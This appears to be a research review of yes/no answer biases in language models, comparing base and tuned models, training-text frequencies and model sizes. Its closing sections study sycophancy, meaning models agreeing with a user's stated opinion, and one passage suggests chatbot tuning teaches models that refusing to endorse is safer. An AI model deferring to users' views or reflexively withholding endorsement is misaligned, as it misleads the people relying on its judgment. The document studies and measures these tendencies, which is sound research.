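| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
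| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o doesn't lean either way. All five lean towards "yes" in Polish, while the German results are mixed.

These results still don't clearly show a yes-bias. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B said "yes" to most of the "agree" questions, so they would also appear biased if they sometimes read "disagree" as "agree". Such misreading can't explain the results for Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, which mostly said "no" to the "agree" questions. But every prompt listed "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the first option could explain all four models' results. Braun's experiment shows that the form of a question changes the answers a great deal, but it doesn't show that models favour "no".

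### Moral questions

The evidence for a no-bias is stronger on moral questions. In their six-language study, Huang and colleagues asked recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of opposite questions about short stories, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?". With plain questions and answers that began with "yes" or "no", all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no". On average the models said "yes" about 39% of the time, whereas a consistent respondent would say it 50% of the time.

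The same models leaned the other way when they answered with a letter. Each letter stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", and the models slightly preferred the statement containing the word used in the question. A question about opposing Elsa's action therefore attracted them to "I oppose" and a question about supporting it to "I support". This happened in all 48 combinations, with an average pull of +0.08. So these models tended to avoid "yes" as a word while tending to affirm whatever the question proposed. (They may also have been echoing the question's vocabulary.)

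Huang's study of ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found that such effects can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a word term of −0.70, meaning a strong bias towards "no", and a position term of −0.21, meaning a bias towards the option printed last. When the prompt said "yes or no", both biases favoured "no", and the total of −0.91 implies that the model said "yes" to only about 5% of the questions. When the prompt said "no or yes", the biases opposed each other, which implies that it said "yes" to about 25%. A consistent model would say "yes" to 50% in either case. The exact sizes are uncertain because the scoring program couldn't read all of this model's replies.

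Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was close to zero, so its bias concerned the word and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna was the opposite case, with a strong verdict attachment that doesn't show up on ordinary yes/no questions. The attachment also appeared when Luna answered with label pairs other than A and B, and all 15 estimates were clearly above zero. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, with a verdict attachment of about +0.3 and a much smaller apparent bias.

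The biases also changed when the models reasoned before answering. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to about −0.2. Luna's apparent bias stayed at about −0.08, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, a change that ordinary yes/no questions alone would not show.

### Logic questions

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* covers the widest range of models on questions with a fixed answer key. Of its 29 models, 15 lean towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The direction can change even within one family. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models score +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, +0.53 at 1.7 billion, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion, −0.39 at 14 billion and −0.17 at 32 billion. (The 4-billion model had to answer in a stricter format than the others, which may have affected its score.)

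The extreme yes-biases are hard to dispute. The smallest Qwen model answered "yes" to nearly all of the valid inferences and also to 84% of the questions that negated them.

It is less certain that the strongest models are biased towards "no". Nine models beat chance both on questions where "yes" is correct and on questions where "no" is correct, and seven of these nine lean towards "no". But the answer key is debatable for some of the questions they get wrong. For example, one premise is that Savir *might* be at a party. In the answer key, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" has the answer "no", and "Is it false that it is probable...?" has the answer "yes". The premise doesn't settle whether Savir's attendance is probable, so a careful reader could answer "no" to both, meaning that neither follows. The second "no" would be scored as an error and add to the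 measured lean towards "no".

Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model on this measure, fits that explanation. It answered 98% of the plain questions about invalid inferences correctly, but only 37% of the negated ones. When the question was whether it is valid or invalid to *conclude* something, which removes the ambiguity, its accuracy over all inferences rounded to 100%. Its overall score of −0.20 is therefore weak evidence of a preference for the word "no".

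In the benchmark paper's comparison using only questions without negation, the most biased models still did badly. On those questions, the bias scores lean towards "yes" for 17 models and towards "no" for 12. This count has a different weakness, because a model that has learned a fallacy as fact will answer "yes" to it even without a general bias towards "yes".

### What is left to explain

Biased yes/no answers are common. All 23 model configurations that Huang tested were measurably biased towards at least one word, position, label or verdict. But the direction of the bias depends on the model, the task and the wording, and the evidence doesn't establish a general yes-bias.

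The older models in the grammar studies tended to say "yes", and the newer models in the moral studies tended to say "no". This difference could come from the questions just as easily as from the age of the models. These studies also don't show whether models approve too much when they grade other people's work. A grader can pass a bad answer because it missed the error, without any preference for "pass".

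The bias runs towards "yes" in some cases and "no" in others, which makes a single cause less likely. If a surplus of "yes" in web text or raters' preference for agreeable answers were the only cause, most models should lean towards "yes" on most tasks. Either could still contribute. For example, pretraining might pull every model slightly towards "yes", and later training might strengthen that pull in some models and reverse it in others.

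Meyer and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't readily explain the biases they found, because sycophancy should push all models towards agreement. This is a good argument against sycophancy as the main cause on personality questionnaires, but a weaker one against post-training in general, since developers use different examples and raters, which could push models in different directions. The study included only tuned models, so it can't show which biases existed before tuning.

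Different kinds of yes-bias may also have different origins. The frequency of "yes" in training text could explain a bias toward the word, but it doesn't directly explain why Luna favors the affirmative verdict even when it answers with letters or symbols. A comparison of training stages therefore has to track each bias separately.

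## Do base models say yes more often than their tuned versions?

Some do, but others say "no" more often. On questions with a right answer, base models usually favor one answer, whether "yes" or "no", more strongly than their tuned versions do. On moral dilemmas, however, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a marked yes-no bias in the chatbot but not in its base model. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made an earlier comparison using opinion surveys.

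| Study | Base and tuned models | Questions | Direction of the bias | Change from base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and Ivanova | Eight pairs (Falcon, Qwen, MPT, OLMo) | Properties of things, bare question | "Yes" in all four families | Bias index −0.156 |
| | Same | Properties of things, two worked examples | MPT switches to "no" | Bias index −0.146 |
| | Same | Short situations, bare question | "No" in three families | Bias index −0.040 |
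| | Same | Short situations, two worked examples | Falcon switches to "no" | Bias index −0.166 |
| *RBCorr* | Llama 3.1 8B | Four sets with right answers | "No" | Bias index closer to zero by 0.09 to 0.56 |
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | Survey questions reworded to invite agreement | Shifts in either direction | Rewording changes the chat models' answers less |
| Cheung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Moral dilemmas | Mostly "no" | Bias appears only in the chatbot |

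All of these are open models from 2023 to early 2025. The developers of the leading closed chatbots don't publish their base models, so outsiders can't compare them with the tuned versions.

### Questions about everyday knowledge

Bhatt and Ivanova tested the base and tuned versions of eight models, two sizes from each of four families. One set has 2,100 questions about properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other has 2,056 questions that each follow a description of a situation: "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in each set.

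For any one question set and prompt, all four models in a family leaned the same way, but the direction could change with the question set or the prompt. With the bare question, every family leaned towards "yes" on the property questions, and all except Falcon leaned towards "no" on the situations. Adding two worked examples turned MPT's slight yes-bias on the property questions into a no-bias, and had the same effect on Falcon's answers about the situations.

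Within a family, the two sizes of base model lean the same way, toward yes or toward no, and their tuned versions follow them. Something the base models share, such as their pretraining text, probably sets the direction. But a simple surplus of "yes" in that text can't explain why the direction changes with the questions.

Tuned models were less biased on average in all four conditions. A fall of 0.156 in the bias index means the lead of "yes" over "no" shrank by 15.6 percentage points, so the share of "yes" answers fell by half that, about 8 points, or roughly 160 out of 2,100.

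The other three differences are harder to interpret because Bhatt and Ivanova don't say whether they subtracted signed biases or only their sizes. This doesn't matter for the bare property questions, where every family leaned towards "yes", but most families leaned towards "no" on the bare situations. If the −0.040 is a signed difference, tuned models said "no" slightly more often than base models on those situations, which for most families would be a larger bias. They describe all four differences as reductions in bias, which suggests that they compared sizes. In that case, only the first number clearly shows base models saying "yes" more often than their tuned versions.

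Eight pairs are also a small sample. The paper expresses each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d). For the property questions, the differences are 1.31 without examples and 0.84 with them. For the situations, they are 0.29 and 0.74. If the base and tuned models were two independent groups of eight, only the difference of 1.31 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A test that compared each model with its own tuned version might be more sensitive, but pairs from the same model family aren't fully independent.

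Learning that a question calls for an answer probably doesn't fully explain why tuned models are less biased. Worked examples give a base model much the same information, so if this were the whole explanation, they should have closed most of the gap between base and tuned models. They did reduce the bias in three of the four families, but the gap hardly changed on the property questions and was larger on the situations.

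### Did tuning change the bias or the knowledge?

The bias index can also fall because a model answers more accurately. *RBCorr*, a later paper by the same two researchers, reports both accuracy and bias for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version, so readers can check this for that pair.

The paper covers 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. It reuses the two question sets above and adds arithmetic ("Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?") and reading comprehension ("Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?"). With a short instruction and two worked examples, the models leaned moderately towards "no". Larger models and tuned models usually balanced "yes" and "no" more evenly.

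*RBCorr* measures bias as the distance between the share of "yes" answers and 50%, which is half the size of the bias index. Combined with the accuracy, this is enough to work out the hit and false-alarm rates, taking the bias to be towards "no" as the paper describes. On the property questions, for example, the base model was right 79.0% of the time, and its share of "yes" answers was 18.5 points too low. It must therefore have said "yes" to 60.5% of the true statements and 2.5% of the false ones. The signal detection formulas then give the following values, where a positive criterion means a bias towards "no":

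| Question set | "Yes" answers, base → tuned | Sensitivity (d'), base → tuned | Criterion (c), base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30% → 34% | 1.7 → 1.9 | 0.75 → 0.64 |
| Reading | 9% → 37% | unreliable | unreliable |
| Properties | 32% → 46% | 2.2 → 2.2 | 0.85 → 0.17 |
| Situations | 20% → 38% | 1.4 → 1.5 | 1.09 → 0.40 |

(The formulas are unreliable for the reading questions because the base model said "yes" to almost none of the false statements.)

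On the properties and situations, tuning mainly made the model more likely to say "yes" and barely changed its ability to tell true statements from false ones. On all four sets, this base model said "yes" less often than its tuned version, the opposite of the earlier study's result for bare property questions.

The corrected accuracies support this reading and don't depend on the assumption of bell curves. The researchers used 100 questions with known answers to estimate each model's bias, then removed it from the remaining answers. Before the correction, the base model's accuracy was between 5 and 28 percentage points below the tuned model's. Afterwards the two were within about 3 points on every set, so most of the base model's lower accuracy came from response bias.

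The tuned Llama also spread its answers more evenly than the base model on all six *RBCorr* sets where the answers are digits or letters. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the base model never answered "2", the label for a contradiction. Tuning may have weakened arbitrary preferences among answer labels, including "yes" and "no", without making the model more or less inclined to agree.

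### Opinion surveys

Tjuatja and colleagues tested for acquiescence by adapting 176 questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel survey. One question originally asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The reworded version begins "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version and measured how much the rewording changed the share of answers choosing the first option, which is "more united" in the original and "yes" in the reworded version. Both options are labelled A, so a constant preference for that letter cancels out.

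The rewording was more likely to change the answers of the Llama 2 base models than those of the chat versions. This is hard to explain by supposing that the chat models were more confident. People stick to their answers more when they are confident, but the models' answers were unlikely to shift significantly even when the models were uncertain.

A leading question is a poor test of yes-bias in the narrow sense, because "Wouldn't you agree" already suggests an answer. The result is better evidence of how easily wording moves a model than of how often the model says "yes" to a neutral question. The chat models also weren't steadier in general, since misspelled words, which make little difference to people, affected them more than they affected the base models. In 29 comparisons where misspellings had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was larger in the chat model 23 times,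 and on average it was 81% larger.

The chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF. Tjuatja and colleagues also tested Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and found no clear effect of the tuning. This is only weak evidence that RLHF made the difference, because Solar's developers used different fine-tuning data.

### Moral dilemmas

Cheung and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. In their first experiment, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than people did. But a model that just tends to say "no" can appear to have this bias when asked whether to act. In the second experiment, they therefore reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" meant not acting and "no" meant acting. The omission bias remained, but most of the models also leaned towards "no", so the wording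 could reverse their advice.

A third experiment used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 in the models. The models' differences would be about 0.10 to 0.34 on the bias index, which is large compared with the differences that Bhatt and Ivanova found between base and tuned models.

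On this forum, "no" can also be the kind answer. 404 Media gives the two forms of the question as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA means "am I the asshole". A model that reassures the user in both cases says "no" twice, so sycophancy, which people usually expect to produce a yes-bias, could produce a no-bias. This explanation is less plausible for the second experiment, which reworked the earlier dilemmas, on subjects such as whistleblowing and assisted suicide.

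The fourth experiment looked for the source of the bias by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

Including Centaur makes this experiment more informative than comparing only the base model and the chatbot. Centaur was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce the bias. The base model might have looked unbiased because it answered haphazardly, but that explanation is less likely for Centaur, which had learned to respond to tasks of this general kind. However, Centaur learned from people's choices, and people showed little of this bias, so its training could have removed a bias that was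 hidden in the base model.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning models as chatbots. Maier, one of the three researchers, was more definite, telling Dolan that efforts to make the model a well-behaved chatbot "induced the biases". Even if that is right, we can't tell from this whether SFT or preference tuning was responsible, since Meta used both.

### Why the results conflict

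Differences between model families probably don't explain the conflicting results. Llama 3.1's 8B base model was more biased than its tuned version on questions with right answers, yet Cheung and colleagues found the bias only in the tuned version of Llama 3.1. Differences in model size could still matter.

The type of question is a more likely reason. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer "yes" and "no" correctly when there is a right answer, which would reduce an arbitrary preference for either. Moral dilemmas usually have no agreed answer to learn from. Developers also train chatbots to be cautious, and a chatbot may learn that refusing to endorse something is safer. The recent chatbots in the six-language study all leaned towards "no" on plain moral questions. If this explanation is right, the same tuning could push a model towards "yes" on factual questions and "no" on moral ones.

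How researchers read the answers may also contribute, since Bhatt and Ivanova used token probabilities and no chat template. Reversing the questions doesn't settle whether the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found concerns the word, its position or the verdict. When Huang reused some of their dilemmas, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from word and position. Chatbot tuning may therefore have made Llama tend to avoid the word "yes" rather than reject what people propose.

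Comparisons between base and tuned models can easily mix the effect of training with the effect of how answers are scored. An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), tested three other biases, including the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. The score for this effect was 0.00 for GPT-3's base model, 0.24 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003. But the study scored the base models by the likelihood of each possible answer and the tuned models by the text they wrote, so some of the increase could come from the change of method.

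The base models' near-zero scores are also ambiguous, because a low score may mean that the model reasons well or that it isn't doing the task at all. Each score is the difference between a model's choices on prompts designed to trigger the bias and its choices on control prompts, so a model that ignores the content and always gives the same answer scores zero.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

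Even with the same questions and readout, a before-and-after comparison is weaker than an experiment. Developers usually release only one finished version of a model. If a bias appears in it, the cause need not be the tuning alone: it could also be something about the base model that affects how it responds to tuning, or chance. (Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples.)

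Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment that separates some of these causes. It covered 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, framing effects and loss aversion, but not yes-bias, so it bears on yes-bias only by analogy.

The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 was the usual collection for OLMo, and Flan for T5. They call this method cross-tuning, and they repeated it with three random seeds, producing 12 tuned models. Models tuned on the same collection should have similar biases if the examples determine those biases, and models with the same base should if pretraining does.

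Base models mattered more than the fine-tuning examples. Itzhak and colleagues represented each tuned model as a list of its 32 bias scores and measured the distances between the lists. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. The averages were closer when the models were grouped by their examples, at 1.24 for the same collection and 1.28 for different collections. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

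The groups overlapped a lot, though. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate, is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base, 0.028 by fine-tuning examples and 0.014 at random. The researchers say the biases come mainly from pretraining. The scores support a larger role for pretraining than for the examples, but they leave a lot of the variation unexplained.

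Comparing a model before and after tuning can point to the wrong stage as the source of a bias. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, neither base model had a measurable belief bias: OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. Their original tuned versions scored −0.32 and +0.50, so tuning would seem to have created both biases. But after the researchers swapped the fine-tuning examples, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Something in each base model apparently determined which way fine-tuning would move it, even though the base model didn't yet show the bias.

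Similarly, even if Llama 3.1's base model has no visible bias toward answering "no" on moral dilemmas, chatbot tuning may be bringing out a tendency learned in pretraining.

Chance also affects the results, since some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Comparing one base model with one tuned version could therefore miss a bias, or find one that another training run would not produce.

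The experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This may have left more of the base model's behaviour intact, though results from the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models partly ease that concern. Cross-tuning swapped only example answers, so it provides no evidence about preference tuning.

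To test whether yes-bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning examples, researchers could take one base model that leans towards "yes" and another that leans towards "no", and fine-tune each on the same collections, which would have different shares of "yes" answers, using several seeds. They would need a different score from the one Itzhak and colleagues use, which subtracts the answers to control prompts and so removes any constant pull towards "yes". If the bias follows the collection, the fine-tuning examples are the stronger cause, whereas if each model keeps its original direction, pretraining is.

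## Does the text models are trained on favour yes?

People answer yes/no questions with a yes more often than a no, both in conversation and in collections of search queries. This doesn't show that the word "yes" is more common than "no" in web text, or that base models learn a yes-bias from that text. Text could favour "yes" in three ways, each of which would give a model a different bias: "yes" could be a frequent word, most yes/no questions could get a yes, or writers could assert far more than they deny.

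### The words "yes" and "no"

"Yeah" is among the 100 most used words in British English, according to Lancaster University's *So…new dictionary sheds light on frequency of words in British English*, which describes counts from 100 million words of speech and writing. But most uses of "yeah" don't answer a question. For *Lexical, Prosodic, and Syntactic Cues for Dialog Acts* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and colleagues, 1998), linguistics students labelled the purpose of each utterance in 1,155 American telephone calls. The paper lists common wordings for answers, agreement with a statement, and two kinds of acknowledgement that keep a conversation going. "Yeah" appears in that list 16,634 times as a complete utterance, and only 10% of those answer a question. "Yes" appears 1,637 times, and 30% of those are answers.

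Counts of "no" are even more misleading. "No" is a determiner in "no evidence" and an abbreviation for "number" in "No. 7". People also say "no" to agree with a negative statement. In the telephone calls, "no" expressed agreement 489 times, compared with 613 for "yes". *Frequency lists*, from UCREL, a language research centre at Lancaster, counts determiners and interjections separately, so the "no" in "no evidence" isn't counted with the "no" in "No, thanks".

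A language model uses the same token for the "No" in "No, it isn't" and the "No" in "No one knows". Across all its uses, "no" is almost certainly more frequent than "yes" in written English, so models should lean towards "no" if they simply prefer the more frequent token. How often each word comes right after a yes/no question matters more for yes-bias.

### Answers to yes/no questions

*An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation* (Stivers, 2010) analysed videos of 17 everyday conversations in Southern California. Of 180 answers to yes/no questions, 130 (72%) confirmed what the question proposed. The telephone calls are similar, with 2,934 yes answers and 1,340 no answers. *Polar answers* (Enfield, Stivers and colleagues, 2018), a study of 14 languages, reports that confirmations outnumber disconfirmations across languages.

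One reason is that people often ask about things they already believe. Of the yes/no questions that Stivers sorted by purpose, 33% were requests for confirmation and 38% were checks on what someone had just said, such as whether a price of sixty-nine dollars was per month. Only 29% were mainly requests for new information. A model that carried the conversational pattern over to a test with equal numbers of true and false statements would say "yes" too often.

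Written collections of questions also lean towards yes. In *BoolQ* (2019), annotators used Wikipedia to answer yes/no questions taken from Google searches, and 62% of the answers in the training portion were "yes". According to *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), the figure is 80% for the answerable yes/no questions in TyDi QA, a multilingual collection. In *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in User-Generated Content* (2023), 41% of the Twitter answers meant yes, 30% meant no, and the rest were hedged or unclear.

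| Source | Questions | Yes, as a share of clear yes and no answers | Log-odds of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stivers | Face-to-face conversation | 72% | 1.0 |
| Jurafsky and colleagues | Telephone calls | 69% | 0.8 |
| *BoolQ* | Google searches | 62% | 0.5 |
| *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* | TyDi QA | 80% | 1.4 |
| *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in User-Generated Content* | Twitter | 57% | 0.3 |

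The last column shows the pull towards "yes" that a model would have if it expected the same share of yes answers on every question. These pulls are modest, so they would mostly affect answers to questions the model knows little about.

However, the table groups answers by meaning, while a model predicts particular words. In the telephone calls, "yeah" made up more than half of the yes answers and "yes" only 17%, or 497. If even half of the 1,340 no answers were a plain "no", the word "no" followed questions more often than "yes". This matters for studies that read token probabilities, such as Bhatt and Ivanova's, which counts "Yes" as an affirmative answer but not "Yeah".

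The Twitter answers show the same gap between meaning and wording. Only 13% of the answers that meant yes contained a positive keyword such as "yes", "yeah" or "sure", while 19% of those that meant no contained a negative one such as "no", "never" or "n't". These are about 5.5% and 5.7% of all answers, so the surplus of yes disappears when counting keywords instead of meanings.

In some other languages, people often confirm without any word for "yes". Enfield and colleagues found that speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, repeated part of the question in 66% of their confirmations. In Brazilian Portuguese, only two of 94 confirmations used "sim", the dictionary word for "yes".

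On the other hand, English speakers usually soften a disconfirming answer or put other words before it, as in "Well, not so much". This makes "no" less likely to be the first word after a question. So these studies don't show whether a model sees "yes" or "no" more often in that position.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of "yes" and "no" in web pretraining text. Researchers sometimes attribute yes-bias to the training data anyway. *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that "Yes" may be over-represented in the training data of models that read images, but gives no figures. It also lists overfitting, training settings and poor understanding as possible causes.

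The share of yes answers probably varies a lot between kinds of web page. A shop's help page may include the question "Can I return my order?" with the answer "Yes". In an article headed "Is this the end of the car?", the answer is often no. If models learn such differences, web text could produce a yes-bias on some questions and a no-bias on others.

### Assertions and denials

The telephone calls also contain far more agreement than disagreement. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Stolcke, Ries and colleagues) reports that 5% of the utterances accept something the other person said and 0.2% reject it, a ratio of about 25 to 1. That ratio understates disagreement, because speakers often counter an opinion by giving another one, which is labelled differently. The callers were also strangers making conversation, and people arguing on a web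 forum may be less agreeable.

Most written sentences contain no negation, since it is usually more useful to know what something is than what it isn't. Psychologists have also observed that people use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, a tendency sometimes called the Pollyanna effect. This is separate from whether a sentence asserts or denies something, since "the war was terrible" is an unpleasant assertion and "the food wasn't bad" is a pleasant denial.

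Next-token training could turn a surplus of assertions into a yes-bias. Writers usually endorse the statements they make and build on them in later sentences, so a model can predict the rest of a document better by treating its statements as true. If this tendency carried over to questions, just asking whether an albatross is a virus would raise the probability of an answer that accepts the idea.

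A large share of affirmative statements in the training text would be weak evidence that the text favours yes as an answer to questions. A question doesn't assert anything, and writers often ask one because somebody doubts the answer. A model that predicts text well should learn this difference between statements and questions.

If the habit carried over, it would pull the model towards accepting the proposition rather than towards the word "yes". The pull should then remain when the model answers with letters, as it does in GPT-5.6 Luna. But Luna was trained further after pretraining, so its verdict attachment could equally come from that later training. Measuring verdict attachment in base models would be a better test.

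### Common-token bias

The best-known evidence that word frequency affects a model's answers comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, sorted texts into 14 topics. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although each topic had the same number of texts. Across the 14 topics, the correlation between how common a label was and how often the model chose it was 0.67. GPT-3 also tended to give common names such as "America" when the correct answer to a factual question was rarer.

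The correlation is based on only 14 labels, so it is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9). The word frequencies came from Google Ngrams, which counts words in books, so they only approximate GPT-3's training text. The labels also differ in more than frequency (a text about an artist may well mention a book). Neither example involves "yes" and "no", so applying the result to yes-bias is an extrapolation.

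Zhao and colleagues also found that when a prompt's worked examples were mostly positive but ended with a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. They call this recency bias. It may explain why two worked examples shifted some of Bhatt and Ivanova's models towards "no", since the example answered "no" apparently came last. If so, the shift reflects the prompt more than pretraining.

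### Subtracting the preference for "yes" or "no"

Bhatt and Ivanova tested the simplest form of common-token bias. For each model, they measured the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" immediately after the token that marks the start of a text. They subtracted these values from the log-probabilities of the same words after each test question. If the bias were only a general preference for one word, the subtraction should have removed it.

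| Questions | Prompt | Change in average bias | Bias remaining, relative to the original | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of things | Bare question | −151% | 51%, reversed | −13% |
| Short situations | Bare question | −136% | 36%, reversed | −6% |
| Properties of things | Two worked examples | −56% | 44%, same direction | +2% |
| Short situations | Two worked examples | −208% | 108%, reversed | −1% |

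The subtraction removed only about 56% of the bias in one setting and went too far in the other three. In the worst case, it changed the average bias by about twice its original size, leaving a bias about as large as before in the opposite direction. (The paper describes this one as doubling, but by its own definition a change of −200% would leave the size the same.)

These percentages can be misleading. The size of a bias can't fall by more than 100%, so the averages must combine yes-biases and no-biases as positive and negative numbers. When model families lean in opposite directions, their biases partly cancel out, and a small average can produce a large percentage change. The averages also mix base models with tuned ones. The result is clearest for the bare property questions, where every family leaned towards "yes". The subtraction left a no-bias about half as large as the original yes-bias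 and made the answers less accurate.

The families switch between yes-bias and no-bias from one setting to another, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the averages. The researchers measure the amount they subtract before asking any question, so it is the same for a model in every setting. If subtracting it reduces the model's yes-bias in one setting, it must increase the no-bias in another. A fixed preference for one word therefore can't fully explain these biases, although it may contribute to them.

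The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often "yes" follows a question, because the probability of "yes" at the start of a text reflects how often documents begin with it, and few documents begin by answering a question. Some models also lack a start token, so the researchers used an end-of-text or padding token instead. Developers usually leave padding out of training, so a model's predictions after a padding token may not reflect the text it was trained on.

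A closer test would keep the question's form and remove only its content. Zhao and colleagues did something like this when they replaced the text to be classified with "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later method that uses random words from the task's own texts. Asking a base model "Does a N/A bask in the sun?" would show whether it gives yes or no the higher probability after questions of that form. Since OLMo's developers publish its pretraining text, researchers could also count the answers that follow similar questions there and compare their frequencies with OLMo's probabilities.

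Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that yes-bias in people is mainly social, since models that learn from text don't reproduce it consistently. But this assumes that the text has a surplus of "yes" for the models to learn, and they didn't measure whether it does. If people mostly confirm things with "yeah", or without any such word, a model could learn accurately how people answer and still have no preference for "yes".

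If the text in a language determined the bias, different models should lean by similar amounts in that language, because developers draw on much the same web pages. In their six-language study of moral questions, Huang and colleagues found that 56% of the variation in the size of the yes/no bias was specific to particular combinations of model and language. Differences between languages that all the models shared can explain at most part of the remaining 44%. All the models leaned towards "no" on plain questions, and that shared lean could still come from text or from the way developers tune chatbots.

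## Does agreement with stated claims grow with model size?

Early studies found that larger models repeated a user's opinions more often than smaller ones did. But on factual questions, larger chatbots usually go along with a user's mistakes less often. Both results concern deference rather than yes-bias, because the user has stated a view, and a model can agree with that view by answering "disagree" to a statement the user rejects.

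### Opinions

The expectation that deference grows with size goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who tested Anthropic's models on survey questions about language-processing research, survey questions for philosophers, and a political quiz. Each question begins with an invented user's self-description. In one, a researcher called Mark says he disagrees that work on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees that most of this work is. The options are "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree", and B matches Mark's view. A model that ignores the user should match the user's view about half the time.

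In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) report that Perez and colleagues found more agreement in larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, and that RLHF didn't reduce it and sometimes increased it. Yao and colleagues summarise the result as showing that RLHF neither adds nor removes the behaviour. Either way, large models agreed with users before any rater had scored their answers, so raters couldn't be the only source of the agreement.

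Wei and colleagues then ran the same three tests on PaLM, a family of Google models. Agreement rose by 19.8% between the base models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, raised it further at every size. It raised agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model, more than making the model nearly eight times larger did.

The researchers saw no clear reason for size to have this effect, but they suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. To match Mark's opinion, a model has to keep track of a "disagree" and a "wrong track" in both his introduction and his question. A model that loses track will choose roughly at random and score about 50%, the same as a model that understands Mark and ignores his opinion. Some of the rise with size could therefore come from better comprehension.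 Asking each model which option Mark himself would choose would help to separate comprehension from the tendency to agree.

### The rerun on OpenAI's models

In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist gave the questions about language-processing research to OpenAI's models. The base models agreed with the user at most very slightly more than chance, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed, as Yao and colleagues recount. The largest GPT-3 base model, davinci, gave the answer matching the user's view an average probability of 53.7%. It had 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model, so if agreement generally grew with size, davinci should have agreed much more.

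The difference in how the prompts ended doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic's prompt had the assistant begin its answer with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist at first left out. Adding those words raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered the score of davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

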